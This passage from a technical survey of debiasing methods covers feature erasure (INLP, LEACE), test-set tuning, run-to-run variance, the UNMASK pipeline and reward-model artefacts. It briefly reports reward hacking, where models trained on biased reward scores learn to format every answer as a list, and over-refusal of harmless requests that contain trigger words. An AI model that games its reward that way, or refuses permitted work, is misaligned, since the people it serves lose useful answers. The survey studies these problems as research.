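A feature is spurious if its sufficiency is low, meaning that adding it to an example often fails to produce the label. Negation is spurious in this sense because it doesn't determine the label alone, but it has high necessity, because changing it usually changes the label. Directors' names have low necessity as well as low sufficiency, so they are irrelevant to the label. To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had RoBERTa replace the feature in 20 sampled examples and relabelled the results themselves. The sample was very small, but the estimates differed widely, at 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for "!!", a marker they had added to MNLI hypotheses as an artificial artefact.

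A model should therefore be invariant only to irrelevant features. Whether a feature is irrelevant in this sense is a separate question from whether it predicts the label in a dataset. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) also draws this distinction, which matters to the dispute over balancing.

Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of erasing features from RoBERTa-large with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect a feature and deletes the direction the classifier uses. After about 300 rounds, overlap was hard to detect, and accuracy on high-overlap pairs that are not entailments fell sharply. Erasing "!!" in the same way had little effect on accuracy, which suggests that the fall was not simply damage from deleting so many directions.

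The distinction also helps explain Mendelson and Belinkov's result. Joshi and colleagues measured compression after four kinds of debiasing.

| Training | Word overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced subsample | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 4.7 | 14.7 |

No method made overlap harder to extract, as expected if the model needs it. Balancing and group DRO made "!!" much harder to extract, while the two losses that use a bias-only model had little effect. Even after balancing, a probe detected "!!" with 97.7% accuracy, so a model can stop benefiting from an irrelevant feature that it still encodes.

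### Exact erasure for linear classifiers

For an irrelevant feature, removal is a reasonable aim, and *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact method for it, provided that only linear classifiers try to recover the feature. The method rests on a simple condition. If $X$ is the representation and $Z$ the feature, no linear classifier can predict $Z$ better than a constant guess if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = z] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every value } z$$

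In other words, examples with and without the feature must have the same average representation. For any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, replacing every example with its group's average cannot raise a linear classifier's average loss. If the two averages are equal, the classifier therefore can do no better than making the same prediction for every example.

Many transformations satisfy this condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the representation least:

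$$r(x) = x - W^{+} \Pi\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $W$ rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, $\Pi$ picks out the directions that covary with $Z$, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Suppose a representation consists of two uncorrelated numbers, which average (3, 1) over examples with "!!" and (1, 1) over equally many without it. LEACE sets the first number to 2 in every example and leaves the second unchanged. For a yes-or-no feature, LEACE deletes at most one direction, whereas INLP may need to delete hundreds.

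Even a precise method harms a model's performance if it erases a feature the task needs. Using LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions made no difference.

Exact erasure does not guarantee unbiased predictions either. The researchers erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and used the result to predict each person's occupation. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the erased representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158.

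One possible reason is that LEACE equalises averages over the whole dataset, not within each label. In Idrissi and colleagues' version of MNLI, 76% of hypotheses with one of the four negation words are contradictions, compared with 30% of hypotheses without one. A score that averages 1 on contradictions and 0 on other pairs, whether or not they contain negation, would therefore average 0.76 on pairs with a negation word and 0.30 on pairs without. Once LEACE makes these averages equal, the score must either stop separating contradictions from other pairs or differ between pairs with the same label depending on whether they contain negation.

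He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable whenever a binary label and a binary feature are associated. They propose equalising the averages within each label instead. In their tests, which used images, this recovered most of the accuracy lost to LEACE on chest X-rays.

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) propose another variant, which erases the feature from the whole dataset but preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label. They also prove that all methods that erase the same directions lead to identical predictions if a linear final layer is retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The variant can therefore help only when the final layer stays fixed or is trained with such a penalty.

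These guarantees do not cover non-linear classifiers, and the later layers of a neural network are non-linear. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

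## Whether gains hold on other artefacts, tasks and training runs

The evidence for debiasing is mostly higher scores on challenge sets, especially HANS. Such a gain means little if the researchers used the challenge set to choose their settings, or if repeating the training would have changed the score by as much. HANS tests only for reliance on word overlap, so a method that reliably improves HANS scores may not help with another artefact or task.

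### Tuning on the test set

Most debiasing methods have a setting for their strength. Researchers cannot find the best value using ordinary validation data, because the artefact still predicts the label there. Clark and colleagues suggest using data with a related but different distribution shift, but none of their tasks had such data, so they chose the penalty strength for learned-mixin on the test sets and disclosed this. The values were 0.03 on HANS, 0.36 on questions about images and 2.0 on SQuAD, so a value copied from one task to another could be wrong by a factor of more than 60. Their other methods needed no tuning.

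In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, debiased focal loss with its default exponent of 2 scored 69.3% on HANS. Trying five exponents and keeping the one that did best on HANS raised this to 72.0%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.8%. This tuning on the test set accounted for about a quarter of the total HANS gain over standard training.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, studied what happens when the validation data has a different mixture of groups from the test data. One of their tasks was to tell from a photograph whether a celebrity is blond. Only 0.86% of the training pictures show blond men. To choose among nine combinations of settings for each method, they scored the models by

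$$\text{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\text{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}$$

where $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the data and $\text{Acc}_g$ the accuracy on it. With $\alpha$ at 1, each group counts in proportion to its size, and with $\alpha$ at 0 all groups count equally. Suppose that one group makes up 99% of the data. A model with 96% accuracy on that group and 50% on the other scores 95.5% at $\alpha = 1$, while a model with 90% and 80% scores 89.9%. At $\alpha = 0$ the scores are 73% and 85%, so the choice is reversed.

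Shrestha and colleagues repeated the selection with values of $\alpha$ from −1 to 2. For group DRO and two other methods that use group labels, accuracy on blond men depended heavily on $\alpha$. The two methods that varied least did no better than standard training. They also could not reproduce the published results of Learning from Failure using its published setting, which gave 86% accuracy on blond men but low accuracy on everyone else.

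### Variation between runs

Two training runs with the same method and data can give very different results on HANS, because the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples vary by chance. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation* averages its HANS scores over four runs for this reason. It cites a 2019 paper by McCoy, Min and Linzen, who found that models with similar ordinary test accuracy can generalise very differently.

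Clark and colleagues trained each of their BERT models eight times. The table shows accuracy on HANS.

| Training | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.4% | 2.4 | 58.0% | 66.0% |
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 3.5 | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 3.7 | 60.6% | 71.5% |
| Learned-mixin | 64.0% | 3.0 | 57.5% | 68.0% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 66.2% | 2.6 | 60.6% | 68.6% |

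With one run of each method, a researcher could have found that reweighting lowered accuracy by more than three points or raised it by more than sixteen. Averages over eight runs are much more reliable. If two methods have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over $n$ runs each, the standard error of the difference between their means is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}$$

Reweighting's gain of 6.8 points over standard training is more than four times its standard error of 1.5 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But reweighting's lead of 1.3 points over the product of experts has a standard error of 1.8, so these runs don't show which of the two is better. Learned-mixin without the penalty gained 1.6 points with a standard error of 1.4, and may not have helped at all.

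Many comparisons use fewer runs. *UNMASK* trains each model three times. On the HANS pairs that break the lexical overlap rule, its BERT models trained with a product of experts scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4%. Last-layer retraining with Kirichenko and colleagues' original recipe could also be unstable. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in the three runs, while RoBERTa's stayed between 87.3% and 87.6%. A different penalty on the last layer's weights made BERT stable, and *UNMASK* uses that version in its main comparison.

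### Data that the method did not target

In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation*, debiasing BERT on SNLI also raised scores on ten other datasets, by an average of 1.2 points with debiased focal loss and 1.1 with the product of experts. The paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between runs, and gains this small could easily fall within that variation.

The gains are consistent, which suggests a real effect, but some of the improvement may come from tuning the debiasing strength for each dataset, an advantage that standard training did not have. For NLI Diagnostics, the researchers chose the strength on MNLI instead, and the gains were 0.7 and 0.6 points, among the smaller ones.

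In *UNMASK*, a product of experts raised BERT's score on HANS by 11 points, but its accuracy on SNLI rose only from 80.1% to 80.2%. The debiased model still scored 23% to 30% on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, below the 33% expected from guessing. In a randomised study of adversarial data, Kaushik and colleagues similarly found gains on adversarial questions but losses on most other datasets.

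*UNMASK* also used its NLI models to classify the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of news articles without further training. Most of the debiased models did slightly worse than standard ones, but Just Train Twice gained two to three points on sentiment. On news topics it gained 9 points with RoBERTa and lost 12.6 with BERT, although BERT's scores varied so much between runs that the loss may be due to chance.

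Researchers hope that a model prevented from using an artefact will learn the task instead. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) designed tests of three debiasing strategies with this goal in mind. The model might instead rely on another artefact, as BERT may have done when debiasing against hypothesis artefacts slightly lowered its accuracy on HANS.

### Several artefacts at once

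Shrestha and colleagues made an image dataset to study this problem. Each image contains a handwritten digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid, and the task is to name the digit. Seven other properties, such as the background colour, the digit's position and the shapes in the other cells, can each take ten values. In the training data, each property has the value linked to the digit 70% of the time. In the test data this falls to 10%, which is chance level, so the properties don't help identify the digit.

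They compared seven debiasing methods on this dataset, the celebrity photographs and a set of questions about images. The table shows some of the results, with every group weighted equally.

| Training | Celebrity photographs | Digits with seven artefacts | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Weighting by group size | 87.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | 88.5% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
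| Learning from Failure | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

Learning from Failure and spectral decoupling, which penalises a model's raw scores for moving away from a set value, need no group labels. No method was best on every dataset. Group DRO worked well on the photograph dataset, which has only four groups, but did worse than standard training on the other two.

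In the digit experiments, the researchers tested the methods that need labels with one property labelled at a time and averaged the results. Group DRO and weighting by group size reduced reliance on the labelled property but not on the other six. Labelling more properties did not solve the problem and lowered group DRO's accuracy. Labelling all seven, with ten values each, would create ten million groups, nearly all of them empty or tiny. On the questions about images, group DRO scored 46.9% with two groups but 10.8% with 115.

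None of these experiments used a text-only task, and the researchers ran the models for the photographs and the questions only once. But text datasets also have several artefacts, and researchers rarely know them all. When the artefacts are few and known, combining bias-only models can work, as it did in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation* for two artefacts in MNLI.

The digit experiment also shows that a more capable model can learn an artefact that a weaker one does not. The original network hardly used the digit's position, because its design makes position difficult to detect. Its accuracy was 2 to 9 points higher on images that fit the position artefact than on those that did not. With added layers that supply coordinates, the gap was 11 to 26 points.

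Work on social bias has found similar side effects. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four mitigation techniques to ten language models and found that reducing one bias, such as gender bias, often made another worse. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* found that mitigation based on some ways of dividing people into groups led to worse results than no mitigation. Sometimes the best way to improve fairness for one set of groups was to train with a different set.

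### Finding artefacts and checking that a model uses them

*UNMASK* aims to find artefacts without guessing in advance which ones matter. It first shows GPT-4o small batches of training examples without their labels and asks for recurring surface patterns. GPT-4o must write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the description and sends faulty lines back for correction. This produced 625 candidates from 5,000 MNLI examples, and removing duplicates and code that did not work left 172.

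A program then runs the code on all 5,000 examples and tests whether each pattern goes with a label. It measures the strength of the link with an odds ratio:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(y \mid b)\,/\,\big(1 - P(y \mid b)\big)}{P(y \mid \neg b)\,/\,\big(1 - P(y \mid \neg b)\big)}$$

where $y$ is the label, $b$ means that the pattern is present and $\neg b$ that it is absent. For example, 53% of the hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, compared with about 28% of the others, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.9. The link has to be significant in 70% of the data and again in the remaining 30%. *UNMASK* keeps the ten patterns with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.

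A link in the data does not prove that a model uses it. *UNMASK* first checks whether the model predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. All ten patterns passed this check. GPT-4o then edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and Qwen3-32B judges the label of the edited pair without seeing the original one. The measure is the average change in the model's probability for the associated label:

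$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(p_\theta(y \mid x_j^{\text{edited}}) - p_\theta(y \mid x_j)\Big)$$

*UNMASK* counts a model as using a pattern if this probability falls by more than three percentage points and the fall is statistically significant. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The table gives BERT's average change for five of these patterns.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change after editing | Verdict |
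|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 points | Both models use it |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 points | Both models use it |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 points | Both models use it |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 points | Only BERT uses it |
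| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 points | Neither model uses it |

BERT's probability fell almost as much for the pattern in the last row as for negation words. But the test had 421 edited pairs for negation and only 27 for the last pattern, too few to detect a fall of this size reliably. *UNMASK* takes the last row as evidence that a strong link in the data need not affect a model, but a larger sample might have changed that conclusion.

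A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 edits kept the correct label, but the edits do not always isolate the artefact. In one contradiction example, the hypothesis says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, because "no one knows this construction style". The edited version says that they "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". Neither word is on the code's list of negation words, so the code treats the negation as removed, although the sentence is still negative. Edits like this may understate a model's reliance on negation. Many edits also remove several patterns together, which can overstate the effect of each one.

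Sentiment classification gave a different result. On two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDb, the statistical stage selected lists of words such as "superb" and "terrible". Thirteen of the twenty patterns occurred often enough to test with edits. Removing the words while keeping the review's verdict changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average, and none of the thirteen passed. *UNMASK* explains that sentiment words are part of what the task measures. Alternatively, a review may contain enough other evidence that BERT does not need any particular word. The experiment used a single run of one model.

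Someone still has to read the list of patterns and decide which ones a model should ignore, because the edit test cannot show whether a pattern is relevant to the task. In CivilComments, the pattern with the largest effect was the presence of words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, but insults are relevant to whether a comment is toxic.

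A full run of the procedure on MNLI cost less than $10 in language-model fees. On CivilComments, the procedure found patterns covering six of the eight annotated identities without using identity labels, missing only "male" and "female".

### Different winners on different tasks

Clark and colleagues tested the same losses on several tasks. VQA-CP contains questions about images, and the typical answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets. The TriviaQA-CP test set contains a type of question left out of training, in this case questions about places. The table gives accuracy on HANS and VQA-CP, F1 on SQuAD passages with misleading sentences, and exact match on TriviaQA-CP.

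| Training | HANS | Misleading SQuAD | TriviaQA-CP | VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.4 | 42.5 | 41.2 | 39.2 |
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 41.6 | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 47.2 | 44.4 | 39.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 64.0 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 48.7 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 66.2 | 51.8 | 47.8 | 52.1 |

Reweighting was the best method on HANS but had almost no effect on the other three tasks. Learned-mixin with the penalty was best on those three, but it was the only method tuned on the test sets. Among the untuned methods, the product of experts was best on two of the three and learned-mixin on the other.

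*UNMASK* compares a wider range of methods. For methods that need groups, it divides the data by label and by whether each pattern is present, then draws equal numbers from each group. The weighted product of experts in the table also gives more weight to examples from small groups. "Balanced fine-tuning" retrains the whole network on the balanced data, not just the last layer. All scores are averages over three runs.

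| Training | BERT, HANS | RoBERTa, HANS | BERT, CivilComments worst group | RoBERTa, CivilComments worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.4% | 74.5% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 78.0% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Weighted product of experts | 65.0% | 78.6% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 56.8% | 76.7% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | No clear gain | No clear gain | 71.8% | 72.1% |
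| Just Train Twice | 58.2% | 72.5% | – | – |

On HANS, the weighted product of experts had the highest average with both models, although its lead over the ordinary product was well within the variation between runs. It raised BERT's score by 12.6 points to 65.0%. This gain is larger than any Clark and colleagues found because *UNMASK*'s standard BERT started ten points lower. Clark and colleagues reached a higher final score, 67.9%, with an ordinary product of experts.

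Tu and colleagues' results suggest that short training may be one reason for the low starting point. *UNMASK* trained BERT for at most five passes through the data, with 1,024 examples per update, or about 1,900 updates on MNLI. The learning rate was set to rise for the first 2,000 updates, so it was still rising when training on MNLI ended.

On CivilComments, last-layer retraining performed best with both models. It slightly exceeded the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with hand-labelled groups, so the automatically found patterns can apparently replace those labels. *UNMASK* suggests that retraining the last layer is enough on CivilComments because the artefacts concern a single distinction, toxic or not, whereas MNLI's are spread over three labels. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment tests it directly.

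In *UNMASK*, last-layer retraining lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI's negation groups from 62.1% to 37.9%, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues had raised worst-group accuracy by almost nine points with the same method. They balanced the data by the negation groups they tested, while *UNMASK* balanced it by all nine patterns BERT used, which may have placed conflicting demands on the new layer. The worst group has only 87 test examples, so each one changes accuracy by more than a point, but a 24-point drop is too large for the small sample to explain.

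RoBERTa had less to gain on HANS, as expected from a better pre-trained model, but on CivilComments it started 3.3 points below BERT. *UNMASK* concludes that stronger pre-training helps with word overlap but does not stop a model from associating identity with toxicity, and may even strengthen that association. The shortage of toxic training examples could also explain RoBERTa's lower starting point. With standard training, BERT's worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians, and just balancing toxic and non-toxic comments is known to help a great deal on this dataset.

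Worst-group accuracy can also rise without an increase in mean accuracy across groups. With the product of experts, BERT's accuracy on its worst CivilComments group rose by seven points, but losses on some groups offset gains on others, leaving its mean over all 16 groups at 77.6%, compared with 77.7% for standard training.

Which list of artefacts works best depends on the training method. A simpler list than *UNMASK*'s contained ten words that often occur in toxic comments, all of them insults. With last-layer retraining, it gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, seven points below *UNMASK*'s patterns, but with a product of experts it gave 69.3%, three points above them. Compared with the simpler lists, *UNMASK*'s patterns made the product of experts better at recognising harmless comments about every identity but worse at recognising toxic ones.

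### Measures of reliance without a challenge set

One can also measure reliance on the artefact directly, without a challenge set. *UNMASK* does this by repeating its edits on debiased BERT models. Last-layer retraining reduced the effect of the edits by 62% and the product of experts reduced it by 52%, but only the product of experts clearly improved accuracy on HANS. A model can become less sensitive to an artefact without getting better at the task, for instance by becoming less sensitive to its input in general.

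Mathew uses a simpler measure, how often a model gives the same answer as a bias-only model. After standard training on SNLI, a small version of ELECTRA gave the same answer as a hypothesis-only model on 49.85% of test examples. Debiasing reduced this to 45.00%, while accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%. Mathew presents this as a substantial reduction in bias.

Lower agreement is not always better, because the bias-only model is often right. A perfect model would agree with it on exactly the examples that it gets right, so perfect agreement equals the bias-only model's accuracy. Mathew gives this accuracy as 45.8% in one place and 57.7% in another. If $a$ and $b$ are the accuracies of the two models, both must be right on at least $a + b - 1$ of the examples, so

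$$\text{agreement} \ge a + b - 1$$

If the bias-only model's accuracy were 57.7%, it would have to agree with the debiased model on at least 46.8% of examples. The reported agreement is 45.00%, so the 57.7% figure cannot describe the same model and test set. If the accuracy is 45.8%, the debiased model already agrees with the bias-only model slightly less often than a perfect model would. Gururangan and colleagues' simple word-based classifier got 67.0% of SNLI right from the hypothesis alone, which suggests that a bias-only model with 45.8% accuracy captures only part of the artefacts.

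The method, which Mathew calls a product of experts, doesn't multiply the two models' predictions. It gives each example the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{c^{1.5} + \epsilon}$$

before normalisation, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $c$ is the bias-only model's highest probability, whichever label that belongs to. An entailed hypothesis that contains "nobody" is a valuable minority example, but if the bias-only model confidently predicts contradiction, the example loses weight along with the real contradictions. In an actual product of experts it would have a large loss. The reported weights also do not follow from the formula. They differ by a factor of ten between a confidence of 0.38 and one of 0.91, where the formula gives a factor of less than four.

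Mathew reports that an ablation found 1.5 to be the best exponent, but the accompanying graph shows a simulation rather than results from trained models. Mathew reports no results on HANS or any other standard challenge set. Mathew's own tests of negation, paraphrase, word overlap and numbers showed gains of 1.6 to 3.3 points, but the paper doesn't include a full table of these results. On 150 SNLI examples with negation and high word overlap, the debiased model scored 82.7% and the standard model scored 78.9%, a difference of about six examples.

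## Whether the methods work for instruction-tuned models and reward models

Most of the experiments so far concern classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels and often learn from hundreds of thousands of examples. Developers now often fine-tune models that already follow instructions and write free text, sometimes on only a few thousand examples. The artefact may then be a tone, a political slant, a persona or the length of an answer. Every training example may contain it, in which case there are no minority examples to give more weight to.

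Some of the artefacts that instruction-tuned models learn are like those that classifiers learn. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, many of which contain words such as "exploit". The model may then refuse harmless requests that contain the same words, much as an NLI model answers "contradiction" when a sentence contains "nobody". In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a language model write harmless requests around the words that most affected refusals, and added them to the training data with helpful answers. This is counterfactual augmentation with little change. They also trained the model to respond in the same way when it could not attend to the standard formatting around a request. Unnecessary refusals fell by over 58%.

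### Artefacts in preference data

A reward model gives an answer a score, and developers train a language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model learns from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt and a record of which one an annotator preferred. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual assumption is that the preferred answer $y_w$ beats the rejected answer $y_l$ with probability

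$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the average of $-\log P$. A lead of one point in the score corresponds to a probability of 73%.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection used to train several open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can lower its average loss on these pairs from 0.693 to 0.644 just by adding 0.64 to the score of every list, whatever the list says. A language model trained on those scores may then turn every answer into a list, an example of what researchers call reward hacking.

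People may like lists, in which case the reward model should favour them. To check, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. The model then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both versions in each pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

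The preference models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, but people usually liked it too, so reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. When only one answer in the training data contained jargon, annotators had chosen it just 54.4% of the time, so a small imbalance in the data can accompany a large error. The average disagreement across all five features was 39.4%.

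Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs that labelled the exaggerated version as worse. Disagreement fell to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, stayed about the same. The method resembles Kaushik and colleagues' counterfactual data, except that it edits the artefact instead of the content. It also teaches the model to penalise the feature, which may be a mistake if people often like that feature. Teaching the model to ignore the feature would require pairs in which neither answer is better.

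### Edited answers and ties

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds such ties in its method, Crome. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of them, which gives a new pair with a known preference.

For the ties, Crome takes two existing answers and puts them under an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so they should score the same, however much they differ in length or formatting. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores, the loss is

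$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. Crome doesn't require anyone to list the artefacts. It keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or with low confidence, which is a form of example selection.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for a version of Gemma-2-9B that compares two answers directly. RRM is an earlier augmentation method that uses comparisons unrelated to the prompt.

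| Training | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

More than nine tenths of Crome's lead over RRM comes from safety and reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues tested six combinations of base model and reward model type. Crome did worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of them and on difficult chat in three, by up to 3.3 points. The edited pairs may therefore have taught the models more about harmful or incorrect content without making them much less sensitive to style.

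A second test, reWordBench, applies 23 kinds of change that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome was more accurate than the other methods on 21 of them. But its accuracy fell almost as much as RRM's between RewardBench and reWordBench (19.8% against 21.5%, in relative terms), so most of Crome's advantage on altered text comes from its higher accuracy on the original text.

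Every version with ties beat the edited pairs alone. Ties from unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, while on reWordBench the best ties came from rewriting the rejected answer until its content matched that of the preferred one. A plausible reason is that a model can learn to give all irrelevant answers the same low score and still favour long answers among relevant ones.

Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 32 answers from Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice for 45% of prompts and RRM's for 22%. But language models are imperfect judges of answers. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three language models chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

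### Splitting the representation in two

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, leave the data unchanged and divide the model's internal representation $h$ into two parts. The score depends only on the "causal" part $z^c$, and the other part $z^{nc}$ is meant to hold features such as length. The encoder, which produces both parts, minimises

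$$L_{\text{pref}}(z^c) + \lambda_1 K(z^c) + \lambda_2 K(z^{nc}) + \lambda_3\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}(z^{nc})$$

The first term is the usual preference loss. The $K$ terms limit how much information each part carries, and the next term requires the two parts together to reproduce $h$. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an added classifier that predicts the preference from $z^{nc}$. Gradient reversal trains the encoder to make this classifier fail, as in Belinkov and colleagues' work on NLI.

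However, Belinkov and colleagues tried to remove the artefact from the representation that the model uses for its predictions, whereas here the reversal removes information about the preference from the part that the score ignores. If length predicts the preference in the training data, the reversal pushes length out of $z^{nc}$. The need to reproduce $h$ then favours putting length in $z^c$, where it can affect the score, and only the limit on information in $z^c$ works against that. The name "causal" therefore describes what the method is meant to achieve, and the case for using it depends on its results.

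The first two columns below cover mathematics and the last covers dialogue. InfoRM limits the information in the representation but does not split it. GoalRM adds a loss that contrasts preferred and rejected answers.

| Reward model | Preferred solution identified | Correct answers after training on the scores | Change in accuracy with an artificial artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | −11.4 points |
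| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | −8.9 points |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | −4.0 points |
| Two-part representation | 70.1% | 74.0% | −1.7 points |

The language model got 66.9% of the answers right before it was trained on any reward model's scores. InfoRM identified the preferred solution almost as often as the standard reward model did, but training on InfoRM's scores made the language model much less accurate. A reward model, like a classifier, can therefore have a weakness that ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal.

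For the last column, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one about 94% of the time. In the test data, preferred and rejected answers had the phrase equally often. The new method was clearly the least affected, but this artefact is a fixed phrase in a fixed position. In ordinary use, the method did worse than the standard reward model on MATH problems (58.4% against 60.2%) and slightly worse on SHP, another preference dataset (53.9% against 54.2%).

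### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Two papers from October 2025 propose inoculation prompting, which is unrelated to the earlier "Inoculation by Fine-Tuning". The developer instructs the model in the training prompts to produce the unwanted behaviour, leaves the training answers unchanged, and removes the instruction at test time.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this on a conventional spurious correlation. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt listed the topics of the review, such as food or ambiance. In the training data, all reviews that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this relationship.

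One of the inoculation prompts was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." Over at least ten runs, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on the correlated data. Prompts that made the same claim about food or shoe size helped much less, so changing the prompt between training and testing was not enough by itself. Telling the model only at test time that ratings can be anything from 0 to 4, whatever the category, made little difference.

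Every training example followed the ambiance rule. The prompt adds a person's description of the artefact, which the data lack. The model can use this description because it can already interpret both the description and the task.

Wichers and colleagues offer a rough model of why this works. Let $t^*$ be how strongly the training answers show a trait, and $t_s$ how strongly the model shows it before fine-tuning when given the inoculation prompt. The trait then changes, in use without the prompt, by about

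$$k\,(t^* - t_s)$$

where $k$ measures how well the effects of training carry over to use without the prompt. Suppose that $k$ is 1, the training answers score 90 for flattery, and the original model scores 10. Ordinary fine-tuning adds 80 points. If the inoculation prompt already raises the original model to 80, fine-tuning adds only 10.

If this explanation is right, prompts that bring out more of a behaviour before training should better prevent the model from learning it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.90 in the sentiment experiment and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other settings. The explanation also predicts that a prompt can block related behaviours as a side effect. When the researchers wanted GPT-4.1 mini to learn empathy but not playfulness, a prompt asking for playful answers prevented it from learning either, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic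 too.

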